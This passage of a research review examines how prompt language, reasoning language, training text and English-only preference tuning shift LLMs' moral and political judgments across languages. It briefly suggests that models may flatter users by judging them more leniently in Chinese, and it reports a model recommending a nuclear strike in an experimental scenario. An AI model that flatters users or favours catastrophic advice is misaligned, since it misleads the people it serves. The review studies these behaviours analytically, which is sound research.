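The last three rows make up the systematic variation, which is only 12% of the total. Language accounts for 62% of this systematic variation and the model for 12%, so the finding that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model is correct, but only for this small part of the total. Most of the remaining 88% comes from the prompts rather than random sampling, since the differences within combinations hardly shrank when five of the models always chose the most probable next word. The ten prompts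 also vary in genre and subtopic, for example a news article about labour markets or an editorial about security, so paraphrasing does not explain all of these differences.

In a separate test, another model judged whether the 11 models helped equally with requests for and against a position. They did in 85.5% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, they gave more help to the request in favour, especially on gender, immigration and climate change. Models whose neutral point depended more on language also tended to be less even-handed (a correlation of −0.65), but 11 models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

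### One set of translations for every model

The prompts in *Clash of Languages* consist of short, interchangeable phrases, so the study needed only 1,770 phrase translations across its 15 non-English languages. Claude Opus 4.7 produced each translation once. An automatic audit with other models gave 88.9% of them the top score for equivalence. Two kinds of check both flagged 124 translations, including 94 for words that set the stance, such as "supporting", "questioning" and "about". In 29 cases, the judge flagged a possible change in the side that such a word expressed. This kind of error could shift the passages for or against a position, which would also shift the scale for measuring neutrality.

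The researchers had no second translation, but they could measure the effect of near-synonyms because each set of neutral prompts used five interchangeable expressions, such as "about", "regarding" and "concerning". After correcting for chance, changing the expression moved the neutral point by 0.163. This was roughly twice the effect of switching to another company's model (0.085), but less than the effect of changing the language (0.284).

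The researchers point out that a new translation would have to move the neutral point much more than a synonym does to explain the whole language effect. It might, because a new translation could also change the topic name, the position, the subtopics and the sentence around them. If three such changes each had an effect of 0.163 and were independent, together they would move the neutral point by

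$$0.163 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.28,$$

which is the entire effect of language. On the other hand, averaging over five expressions already cancels some of the oddities of individual words, and none of the topic names or positions were among the 124 flagged phrases. The control makes a pure translation artifact less likely without ruling it out.

The models' agreement with one another is ambiguous in the same way. For each model, the average result of the other ten predicted which languages lean which way on each topic, with a mean correlation of 0.61. Without the noise from having only ten passages per combination, the correlation would be about 0.9. The models may agree because they learned from similar text in each language, or because they were all given the same translated phrases. If the Japanese phrase for "democratic governance" had a slightly different meaning from the English, all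 11 models could shift together on democracy, and their agreement would look like an effect of the Japanese language rather than of the translation.

Some details make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Language explained about as much of the variation on technical topics (7.1%) as on value-laden ones (8.1%). One would expect a larger difference if the prompt language brought out people's values. One of the most consistent gaps is between Chinese and Portuguese on public transport, where all 11 models differ in the same direction. The models had to support or oppose "urban mobility", a vague phrase that a translation could easily make more or less specific.

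The Political Compass results support the first explanation, since the newer models in that study shared a shift on the social axis that remained after a second translation. But Spanish and French are closely related to English and have plenty of training text, so the result may not extend to languages like Swahili, which had the most flagged phrases in the audit of the 16-language study. The direct test would be to translate the 1,770 phrases again independently and check whether each language still produces the same leanings on the same topics.

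In an appendix, the researchers compared the neutral points with World Values Survey answers on the 11 topics for which they found suitable questions. After correcting for 11 tests, they found no significant correlation on any topic. With only 16 languages, even a single test would need a correlation of about 0.5 to reach significance, so the tests could have missed a moderate link. The survey also measures something different. On immigration, for example, it records what people think, while the neutral point records how a model's neutral text compares with its own arguments for and against immigration. The comparison therefore does not support the view that a language brings its speakers' values with it, but it is only weak evidence against that view.

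## Whether the shift comes from reading or from reasoning in a language

When a user writes to a model in Chinese, the model reads Chinese and may also write out its reasoning in Chinese. Either could change its verdict. The Chinese wording may make the same events look different, or the model may understand the events perfectly well but reach a different conclusion when it reasons in Chinese. Researchers can't determine which of these happened by translating the whole prompt.

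Li and colleagues separate the two by adding mixed conditions, in which a model reads a story in English and reasons in Chinese, or the reverse. Each condition has a rate of harsh verdicts, meaning the share of stories in which the model decides that the storyteller was in the wrong. Suppose one model gives these rates:

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45% | 38% |
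| Story in Chinese | 43% | 35% |

Let $Y(s, r)$ be the rate when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$, with E for English and C for Chinese. The effect of each language is the average change in the rate when only that language switches:

$$\Delta_{\text{story}} = \frac{|Y(C,E) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(E,C)|}{2} = \frac{2 + 3}{2} = 2.5$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{|Y(E,C) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(C,E)|}{2} = \frac{7 + 8}{2} = 7.5$$

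This invented model is three times as sensitive to the language it reasons in as to the language it reads.

The main experiment used the 847 Reddit stories and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas. The researchers adapted the Chinese dilemmas from a multiple-choice benchmark, rewriting them as first-person posts in the style of the Reddit stories. Nine of the 13 models completed all four conditions. Of the other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and two produce no separate reasoning.

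### Net shifts and flipped verdicts

Most models were more lenient in Chinese. The rate of harsh verdicts was lower in the all-Chinese condition than in the all-English condition for 9 of the 13 models on the Reddit stories and for 12 on the Chinese dilemmas. In the conditions that mixed the two languages, switching the reasoning language changed this rate about twice as much as switching the story language, which suggests that the shift comes mainly from the reasoning. But averaged over nine models, the two switches flipped similar numbers of individual verdicts.

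| Language switched | Reddit: shift in rate | Reddit: verdicts flipped | Chinese dilemmas: shift in rate | Chinese dilemmas: verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 3.5 points | 18.3% | 3.3 points | 16.1% |
| Reasoning | 7.2 points | 17.8% | 6.9 points | 13.1% |

On the Chinese dilemmas, the story language even flipped more verdicts than the reasoning language did.

Both results can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate. If a share $a$ of verdicts goes from harsh to lenient and a share $b$ goes from lenient to harsh, then

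$$\text{verdicts flipped} = a + b, \qquad \text{shift in rate} = |a - b|.$$

Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts on the same story, one reached by reasoning in English and the other in Chinese. The verdicts differed in 2,518 pairs. In 1,710 of these, the verdict was harsh with English reasoning and lenient with Chinese reasoning, and in 808 it was the other way round, a net shift of 6.9 percentage points. Changing the story language produced flips that were closer to balanced. On the Reddit stories, the averages imply that about 11% of verdicts moved one way and 7% the other. The direction also varied between models, so the story language had no significant overall effect on harshness.

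Changing the story's language flips judgments in both directions about equally often, as chance and small differences in wording would. These flips are also less common than those van Nuenen and Sachdeva got by retelling English stories in another style, so they are weak evidence of any effect specific to Chinese. The shift from changing the reasoning language is harder to attribute to noise because it mostly goes one way.

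The size of the effect is uncertain. On Reddit, the model-by-model rates in the paper's appendix give average shifts of 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the story language, not 7.2 and 3.5. Some of these rates can't be right. For example, Grok's rate on English stories rises by 19 points when it reasons in Chinese, but the paper reports that only 12% of its verdicts flipped. A rate can't change by more than the share of verdicts that flip. In both sets of figures, the reasoning language has the larger average effect.

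That average also depends heavily on a few models. When the researchers repeated the Reddit experiment on eight models using Google Translate, changing the reasoning language shifted judgments by an average of 7.8 points, and changing the story's language shifted them by 3.4. The reasoning shift was 27.9 points for Ernie, 10.4 for DeepSeek and 7.7 for Nemotron, a small Nvidia model. In the other five models (Claude, GLM, GPT-OSS, Grok and Qwen), both shifts averaged 3.3 points, so for most of the models the reasoning language didn't clearly matter more.

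### Harsher judgment or changed priorities

A model that condemns fewer people when it uses Chinese may have different priorities in that language, such as putting loyalty above equality. It may also have the same priorities but a higher threshold for condemning anyone.

To distinguish these, Li and colleagues had five models score each story from −2 to 2 on the six concerns of the MFQ-2, according to whether the storyteller acts on the concern or against it. They split authority into family and society, which makes seven scores $x_d$ per story. For each model and condition, they then fitted

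$$\log \frac{P(\text{harsh})}{1 - P(\text{harsh})} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d\, x_d.$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ measures general harshness, and each weight $\beta_d$ measures how much a concern affects the verdict. A change in the intercept alone makes a model harsher or milder, while a change in the order of the weights is a change in its priorities.

Ernie shows the first pattern clearly. On the Reddit stories, its intercept fell from 0.218 in the all-English condition to −0.939 in the all-Chinese one. For a story that scores 0 on every concern, this lowers the probability of a harsh verdict from 55% to 28%. Its weight on care barely changed, from −0.76 to −0.80. The negative weight means that a harsh verdict is less likely when someone acts out of care. Across all the models, the ranking of the concerns stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.88 between conditions. Li and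 colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. Farid and colleagues also found that verdicts varied more between languages than the reasoning behind them did.

But a model's ranking of values can stay stable while the weights change considerably. Grok's weight on purity was −0.07 in English and −0.32 in Chinese, a difference that may barely affect the order. The weights are also averages over hundreds of stories, so a model's priorities could change on particular ones. In one of the Chinese dilemmas, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. A model condemned this as censorship in English but excused it in Chinese, noting that social media management in China emphasises "a clean cyberspace". Li and colleagues describe such cases as showing "genuinely different moral frameworks", which fits their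 general conclusion only if these cases are uncommon.

The storyteller is always the person asking, so a model that condemns fewer storytellers in Chinese may be flattering its users more without being more tolerant of what they did. The shift also doesn't look like a move towards Chinese people's judgments. On the Chinese dilemmas, the original annotators' answers correspond to a harsh rate of 50%. The 13 models averaged 32.6% in English and 28.9% in Chinese, so switching to Chinese moved them further from the annotators. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact 50%, since it may partly reflect how the dataset was built.

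### What else the instruction changes

The prompts also tell the model that it is a native speaker of Chinese or English, so it may be playing a person from China or an English-speaking country.

Li and colleagues tested whether the effect is purely role-play, using 30 stories and three models. Compared with the English prompt, the "native Chinese speaker" prompt flipped 50.0% of Ernie's verdicts, 28.6% of Qwen's and 11.5% of Claude's. Another prompt, which asked for an answer in Chinese using the moral standards the model would apply in English, flipped 36.7%, 25.0% and 7.7%. The researchers take these remaining flips as evidence that the effect isn't purely role-play. But the reductions amount to only about four verdicts for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude. The test also didn't include a reworded English prompt, so it can't show how many verdicts would have flipped from a change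 of wording alone.

When told to reason in English about the Chinese dilemmas in their original language, Ernie always reasoned in Chinese. Yet its rate of harsh verdicts was 43.6% with that instruction and 31.5% with the instruction to reason in Chinese. The language of its reasoning can't explain this 12-point difference, so something else in the instruction must have caused it. The obvious candidate is the native-speaker role. This matters because Ernie contributes more than any other model to the average effect of reasoning language. In the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language moved the rate by 5.2 points and the story language by 3.5, so the two effects were much closer in size.

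The length of the reasoning is another possible cause. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. However, the researchers counted characters, and Chinese needs far fewer of them. The sentence "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" has more than 60 characters in English and fewer than 20 in a natural Chinese translation. The writing system could therefore account for most of the difference in length, and the models may have reasoned nearly as much in Chinese as in English.

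Translation mainly complicates measuring the effect of the story language. When only the reasoning language changes, the model reads the same story, so a mistranslated sentence can't by itself cause the shift. The Chinese versions of the Reddit stories differed from the originals in more than language, because DeepSeek-R1 was told to adapt them culturally where appropriate. In one story, YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, and a text message became a WeChat message. These details strongly suggest that the events take place in China. With Google's translations, the average fall in harsh verdicts between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions was 2.6 points instead of 5.6, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

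If a model follows an instruction to reason in a particular language, that establishes only which language it writes in. Its middle layers may still route the processing through English, and the written reasoning may not determine the verdict. Li and colleagues compared each model's English and Chinese reasoning about the same story. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, 14.5% of verdicts still flipped, compared with 19.3% overall. I would expect a larger drop if the written reasoning determined the verdict, although two texts about the same events can score as very similar even when their conclusions are opposite. The rate fell to 2.9% when the final explanations were also very similar, but this is expected because an explanation usually reveals the verdict.

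### Other experiments on the reasoning language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* uses the same design with English and Japanese, without asking the model to be a native speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advises a nuclear-armed country that is already certain to win a contest over a resource. The table shows how often the model chose to launch in 30 runs per condition.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
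|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

By the formulas above, the reasoning language has an effect of 64.5 points and the prompt language 21.5. So the reasoning language can have a large effect without a native-speaker role. But with an English prompt, adding the instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, almost as large a change as the drop to 37% with Japanese reasoning. The decision seems easy to shift in either direction, and the instruction evidently affects it in some way besides setting the reasoning language.

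Without that instruction, the considerations that Sonnet mentioned also varied with the prompt language. The prompt contained no moral vocabulary, but words such as "civilians" or "genocide" appeared in 80% of the Japanese replies and 43% of the English ones. This looks more like a change of priorities than the Chinese results do, but it could also occur if the model first decided not to launch and then gave reasons. Sonnet never launched in Japanese or French in this scenario, so Japan's history may not explain the Japanese result. When neither side was ahead, however, it launched in 90% of French runs and 17% of Japanese ones, so Japanese had an additional effect there. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

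Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, isolated the reasoning language more cleanly by keeping the question and the final answer in English. They began the model's reasoning with a short phrase in another language, which didn't mention a native speaker, and the model continued reasoning in that language. They asked each World Values Survey question 15 times and measured the spread of the answers on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 100. For Qwen3 8B, the spread was 40.0 when the model always reasoned in English, 52.0 when the question was translated into 15 languages, and 59.0 when the model reasoned in a different one of those languages each time. The three conditions ranked in the same order for the three other models.

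The reasoning language can change answers about values even when the question stays the same. But the variation in answers doesn't show whether reasoning in Italian brings them closer to the answers Italians give, and some of it may be noise. On a separate set of open-ended questions, 28.6% of Qwen3 8B's answers were distinct when it reasoned in English, 41.3% when it always reasoned in Hebrew and 43.7% when it used all 15 languages. Hebrew alone produced most of the extra variety, as would be expected if the model reasoned less reliably in an unfamiliar language.

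Direct evidence shows that models reason worse in some languages. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, gave models dilemmas in six languages and asked them to decide from the viewpoint of a character whose values the prompt described, so that each case had a correct answer. Making Qwen3 4B reason in the language of the question lowered its average score by 2.17 points out of 100. After training on examples of its own successful reasoning, the model scored 2.02 points higher than the original even when it had to reason in that language. The drop therefore came at least partly from a lack of training.

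Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a model to reason in Japanese instead of telling it to. The model's score on a test of everyday morality written in Japan fell from 88.3% to 86.7%, though it should have risen if reasoning in Japanese brought Japanese norms with it. Its score on a translated American and British test also fell, from 75.9% to 72.2%. Jinnai suspects that the training, which was mostly on mathematics and code, weakened the model's social judgment in general. A model given the same training in English would have helped to check this.

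Both studies also found that models often reason in English when the question is in another language. Without special training or prompting, Qwen3 4B reasoned in the question's language less than 1% of the time for most languages tested, with Chinese the main exception. On Japanese versions of three mathematics, science and coding tests, only 33–43% of Qwen3 8B's reasoning texts contained any Japanese script. A reasoning model that gives the same moral verdict in English and Hindi may therefore have reasoned in English both times. Researchers need to record the reasoning language before concluding that language makes no difference.

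## How training text in each language shapes the answers

Models reason less reliably in some languages than in others, and a shortage of training text is a likely cause. The amount of text in a language could also affect a model's judgments, as could who wrote it, what they wrote about, and how much of it was translated from English.

### Amount, authorship and translation

Suppose people in some country rate divorce 3 out of 10 on average. The people who write online there are younger and more urban, so their texts lean towards 5, while English text leans towards 7. If half the text in the country's language is a translation from English, the average view in it is

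$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 7 = 6.$$

A model that has read very little of this text may misread the question and answer erratically, or fall back on what it learned in English and answer close to 7. With more text, its answers should settle near 6, but adding still more of the same kind will not bring them to 3.

If the amount of training text is the main cause of the differences between languages, the errors should be largest in low-resource languages, have no consistent cultural direction and shrink as developers add text. If authorship matters more, answers should lean towards the views of the people who write most of the text, even in a language with plenty of it. Waight and colleagues found such a lean in Chinese, where state media supply much of the text about politics. If translation matters more, a model could be fluent in a language and still give nearly the same answers as in English.

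Developers can also improve one of these properties while worsening another. Adding machine-translated text gives a model more training in a language but lowers the share of its training text that comes from local writers.

### Survey errors and the size of the web

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested whether the amount of text available in a language affects a model's error rate. They put 94 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo for 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Ethiopia and Amharic. They estimated the amount of text from the logarithm of each language's share of the world's websites. This measure accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for the older GPT-4-turbo. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the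 design still shows what such a correlation can and can't establish.

Every prompt told the model to respond as a citizen of the country. GPT-4o could therefore have used English text about Ethiopia to imitate Ethiopians, without learning anything about their values from Amharic text. Text about a culture, in any language, affects what a model can produce. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had an open model write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. It named more culture-specific items for cultures that appeared often in its training data, and none for some of the rare ones. Asking GPT-4o about Ethiopia in both Amharic and English would help separate what it learned from text in each language.

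Another problem is that the definition of an error treats the two ends of a scale differently. An answer counted as wrong if it missed the country's average by at least 50% of that average. If a country averages 2 out of 10, an answer of 3 is an error, but if it averages 8, any answer from 5 to 10 counts as correct. Reversing the scale would therefore change which answers are errors, even though they would be just as far from the country's average. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is arbitrary and tried others, finding the strongest link at around 60%, but any proportional threshold has the same problem.

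On the survey's questions about whether an action is justifiable, low numbers mean disapproval, so a one-point miss is more likely to count as an error in countries where people disapprove strongly. This may partly explain why errors on ethical questions were more common in low-resource languages.

Even a better measure of error would leave the cause uncertain, because countries with a lot of online text also tend to be richer and closer to Western values. If GPT-4o gave roughly American answers for every country and the amount of text had no effect, its error rate would depend only on how far a country's values are from American ones. If that distance had a correlation of −0.66 with the web measure, the amount of text would still appear to explain $0.66^2 \approx 44\%$ of the variation. Wealth could produce the same pattern, and 21 pairs are too few to adjust reliably for several related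 causes.

Some individual results also don't match the amount of text available in the language. Mandarin has the same share of websites as Indonesian (1.2%), but its error rate was so high that the researchers left it out of the analysis. The Chinese survey also lacked 18 of the questions, so the two languages aren't fully comparable. Hindi and Swahili did better than their web shares would predict, possibly because many people in India and Kenya use English. The countries with the largest errors included Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan. Three of them score poorly on internet freedom, and Kazemi and colleagues point out that text from such places may not show what people there think. If so, adding text from different writers would help more than adding more text from the same ones.

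Jin and colleagues found no effect of a language's number of speakers, but that isn't evidence against an effect of the amount of training text, because a language with more speakers can have fewer websites. Hindi has about 350 million native speakers and 0.04% of websites, while Greek has 13.5 million native speakers and 0.5% of websites.

Other evidence suggests that training on more text or more languages isn't enough to make a model handle different cultures well. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested how models handle names and terms associated with Arab and Western cultures. The models treated the two cultures more evenly in English than in Arabic. In Arabic, they had trouble even with terms that appeared often in the training data if those terms had several meanings or resembled words in another language that uses the Arabic script. *Do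 Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found no convincing evidence that multilingual models capture cultural differences in moral judgment better than monolingual ones.

### Text translated from English

Machine translation can now produce far more text than some languages have online. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. The translated collection is 182 times as large as the biggest comparable collection of original text in Maltese, and 153 times as large in Irish. A model trained on both Maltese collections in full would get less than 1% of its Maltese from the original texts.

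To see what such a model would miss, the researchers trained four small models with the same design, two on original Norwegian text and two on text translated into Norwegian. The models trained on original text were better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. Late in training, the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian adaptations of American tests of common sense and elementary science. That advantage may come from the English source text, which the researchers had chosen for its quality, rather than from translation itself.

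These tests measure knowledge, so they don't show whether a model trained on translations would judge a family quarrel as an American would. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, came a little closer to values by testing whether models can recognise toxic language in Indonesian, because deciding whether a remark is rude or hateful depends partly on local norms. They trained small models on original or translated Indonesian text, then gave them all the same further training for each task. The table shows the accuracy of the largest models, averaged over the categories in each task.

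| Text in pretraining | Sentiment | Logical inference | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Indonesian | 63.7% | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| Translated from English | 62.6% | 61.6% | 45.2% |
| Translated, then some original | 63.7% | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| None | 56.0% | 37.1% | 41.0% |

In detecting toxic language, pretraining on translations was only about four points better than no pretraining. The translated collection's size, about a third smaller than the original one, is unlikely to explain why it did worse than original text, since the same model nearly matched the one trained on original text on sentiment and beat it on inference. Adding some original text recovered about a third of the loss. The result shows a loss of local knowledge but only suggests a loss of local values, because recognising an insult is different from deciding how wrong it is to insult someone.

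### Tracing a model's answers to its training text

Outside researchers usually can't check what a model was trained on. They can with OLMo-2, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of the training data. Farid and colleagues used this data to search for the sources of the model's moral reasoning in six languages.

Their method comes from Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, and looks for stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data:

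1. An index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase almost as one looks up a word in a dictionary.
2. For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest stretch starting there that also occurs in the training data. It drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
3. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, $p(t_1) \times p(t_2) \times \dots \times p(t_n)$, and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. These are usually long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the original tests, keeps at most 23.
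4. For each remaining stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and answer.

Farid and colleagues traced 26,382 English answers, 6,072 Chinese answers to questions originally written in Chinese, and 194 answers from the native dataset in each of the five non-English languages. They report that about 3% of the text in the English answers matched the retrieved documents. On the native dataset, the figure ranged from 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. They conclude that the model generalises from its training text and rarely copies it.

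The filter in the third step discards the more ordinary matches, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Only about 1% of the matched text was in the verdict itself, but this means little because the verdict was a single number. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training data equally often, which is better evidence that the model did not get its correct verdicts by copying.

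The sources of the retrieved documents varied considerably with the language of the answer. The main web crawl supplied more than 90% of the documents for English answers, 72–78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese and only 18% for Russian. Many of the other Chinese matches came from a collection of computer code, while the Russian matches came more often from later stages of training. OLMo-2 learned mainly from English, so its training text in other languages may be concentrated in particular collections. The later stages also contain more step-by-step explanations, which resemble moral arguments in form, whatever their content.

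Most of the retrieved web pages were in the language of the answer: 97% for English, 89% for Chinese, 85% for Spanish and even more for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. But in the paper's list of the ten most frequently matched pages per language, only one of the ten for Hindi is in Hindi, and only four of the ten for Russian are in Russian. The percentages could still be right if the less frequently matched pages are overwhelmingly in the language of the answer, but they don't mean that each answer is based on local writing about morality.

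Another reason for caution is that an answer can share a phrase such as "from the point of view of those affected" with a page that has no bearing on the dilemma. The top matches for English include a textbook chapter on ethical decisions and a debate about utilitarianism. Those for Chinese include essay-writing services, commentary on the video-game industry and an article about a restaurant's design, and those for Russian include a page about financial trading.

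Farid and colleagues argue that local sources did not lead to local moral reasoning, since explanations in most languages relied on similar ethical frameworks. The evidence is indirect, because the explanations came from Qwen 3.5 27B and the traced sources from OLMo-2. OLMo-2's agreement with human judgments on the native dataset was also much lower in Arabic (0.17) and Hindi (0.13) than in English (0.71), so it may not have produced enough usable judgments in those two languages to show whether its reasoning was local.

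Both papers warn that a match between an answer and a training document doesn't show that the document influenced the answer. A model may learn an attitude from thousands of texts without repeating a phrase from any of them, and it may repeat a common phrase that had no effect on its verdict. To show influence, researchers would have to change the training data and see whether the answers change.

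### Training on controlled mixtures

Comparing existing models is a poor way to measure the effect of training languages, because the models differ in much more than their mix of languages. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used English questions to place ten models on a map of the world's values. All ten, including four Chinese models, landed in the half associated with self-expression, where Western countries tend to be. But changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, so a model's position is weak evidence of the effect of its training text.

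In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of three models, each on one of 9 to 13 datasets in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, then tested their cultural knowledge, values and norms. No property of the text, such as its variety of vocabulary, predicted the results across all models and languages. However, they varied only the kind of text within a language, not the proportions of different languages.

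No published experiment appears to vary the mix of languages in pretraining and then measure moral judgments. Waight and colleagues come closest, by training a model on additional Chinese political text. However, they measured attitudes toward a government, and they varied who wrote the text more than how much of it there was.

A direct test would be to train several copies of a model on the same English text but different Hindi text. One pair of copies would differ only in the amount of Hindi, a second only in whether Hindi speakers wrote the text or a program translated it, and a third only in which Hindi speakers wrote it. If amount is the main cause, doubling the Hindi text should make the judgments more consistent, wherever the text came from. If authorship matters, copies trained on equal amounts of text by different writers should disagree in predictable directions.

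The translated collection would allow another test, because it contains the same documents in each of its 36 languages. If a model were trained only on this collection, its training text would express the same opinions in Finnish and Italian. If the model still judged dilemmas differently in the two languages, differences between the views of Finnish and Italian writers could not be the reason.

Researchers would need to test these models before and after preference tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models already distinguish between concerns such as care and loyalty after pretraining, and that later training changes some of these distinctions. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) considers later training the more plausible source of a model's values, because developers are unlikely to have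 manipulated web text on a large scale. But web text carries values even if nobody manipulates it, because ordinary writers express their own. The two papers' conclusions are compatible if pretraining teaches a model a range of moral views and tuning affects which of them it expresses.

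## How far value training carries over between languages

Developers have more control over a model's values in preference tuning than in pretraining, but they often tune mainly in English. How much this changes answers in another language, such as Hindi, depends on how much of the model's internal processing the two languages share. If an English and a Hindi question about lying produce similar hidden states, training that changes the answer to the English question will also change the answer to the Hindi one. Otherwise, much of the change may be limited to English answers.

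Let $t$ be the share of a change that carries over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If English training moves the English answer by $\Delta$, the Hindi answer moves by $t\Delta$, and the gap between them (Hindi minus English) changes from $G$ to

$$G' = G - (1-t)\,\Delta.$$

Suppose a model rates the acceptability of a white lie 6 out of 10 in both English and Hindi, and training in English lowers the English rating to 2. With full transfer ($t = 1$), the Hindi rating also falls to 2. With $t = 0.5$, it falls only to 4, so the training has created a two-point gap that has nothing to do with what Hindi speakers think. But full transfer doesn't close an existing gap. If the Hindi rating had started at 8, it would have fallen to 4, still two points above the English rating.

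### Training a model to avoid toxic language

The best-understood case is toxic language, such as insults and threats. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train six open models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation. DPO makes the harmless continuation more likely relative to the toxic one. They then gave the models prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt.

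Training reduced the share of prompts for which mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers trained under 2% of the larger models' parameters to save computing power, and they think this is why those models improved less.

To find out why English training worked in other languages, they looked at mGPT's neurons. In simplified form, each layer adds the following to the hidden state $x$:

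$$\sum_j f(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j.$$

The vector $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ detects, $f$ turns the strength of the match into an activation, and $v_j$ is what the neuron adds, which makes some words more likely. Using English text, the researchers found 36 of the 196,608 neurons that were active on toxic prompts and pushed the model towards toxic words. Several of these neurons promoted words with related meanings in many languages at once. Turning down all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO training in English had a similar effect, lowering the neurons' activations in every language.

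This also suggests why some languages benefit less. If a Korean prompt produces a hidden state unlike that of its English translation, that state matches the patterns $k_j$ less well, and suppressing those neurons has less effect. The researchers measured this similarity by how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using mGPT's hidden states. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches (a correlation of 0.73). Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and had the least text in mGPT's pretraining.

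Later evidence is stronger for the role of training text than for this measure of similarity. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, trained four newer chat models with DPO on English data, which reduced toxicity in English and other languages in all four. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, toxicity fell more in languages with more text on the web, though the correlations were moderate (0.4 to 0.6). Greater similarity between hidden states predicted a larger reduction only in Gemma 2, and in Aya Expanse it predicted a smaller one.

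The training also made Llama 3.1 reply in the language of the prompt less often and made two Aya models less fluent. One German prompt produced a toxic reply in German before training and a harmless reply in another language afterward. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only replies in the prompt language, so such switches don't count as improvements. Researchers who test values need the same precaution, because a model that starts answering Hindi questions in English could seem to have adopted in Hindi the values it expresses in English.

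Other kinds of harm avoidance carry over less well. According to earlier work that Li, Yong and Bach cite, training a model to refuse malicious requests in English has limited effect in other languages, even in Chinese, which has plenty of text. This may be because a few shared neurons can promote insults in many languages, while refusing a request requires the model to recognise the user's intent.

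### Training a model to take a side

Few people want a chatbot to insult them in any language, so developers can aim to reduce insults in every language. On contested questions, such as how much welfare the state should provide, training that carries over between languages would spread one group's opinions to everyone else.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), an early study, showed that tuning can change which country's opinions a model favours. It compared models before and after tuning, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans; the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. The gap in favour of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to Chinese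 people, but did not change significantly relative to Germans or Australians. The questions were in English, so the study does not show whether the change carried over to other languages.

The researchers also found that about 13% of one supposedly English tuning dataset was in other languages, including more than 23,000 Korean examples. If a model's Korean answers change after such training, the Korean examples may be the cause. In another test, a reward model, which scores answers during preference tuning, ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls. Yet the chat model tuned with it ranked them much as its untuned version had. Tuning may therefore have little effect on opinions about subjects that its prompts don't cover, even in English.

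Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested other languages, but used ordinary text prediction rather than preference tuning. They trained a small model, mT5, on 2,000 sentences in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian, then put 237 questions based on the World Values Survey to it in 13 languages. Training on the Bible or the Quran changed 9–43% of the answers, depending on the languages.

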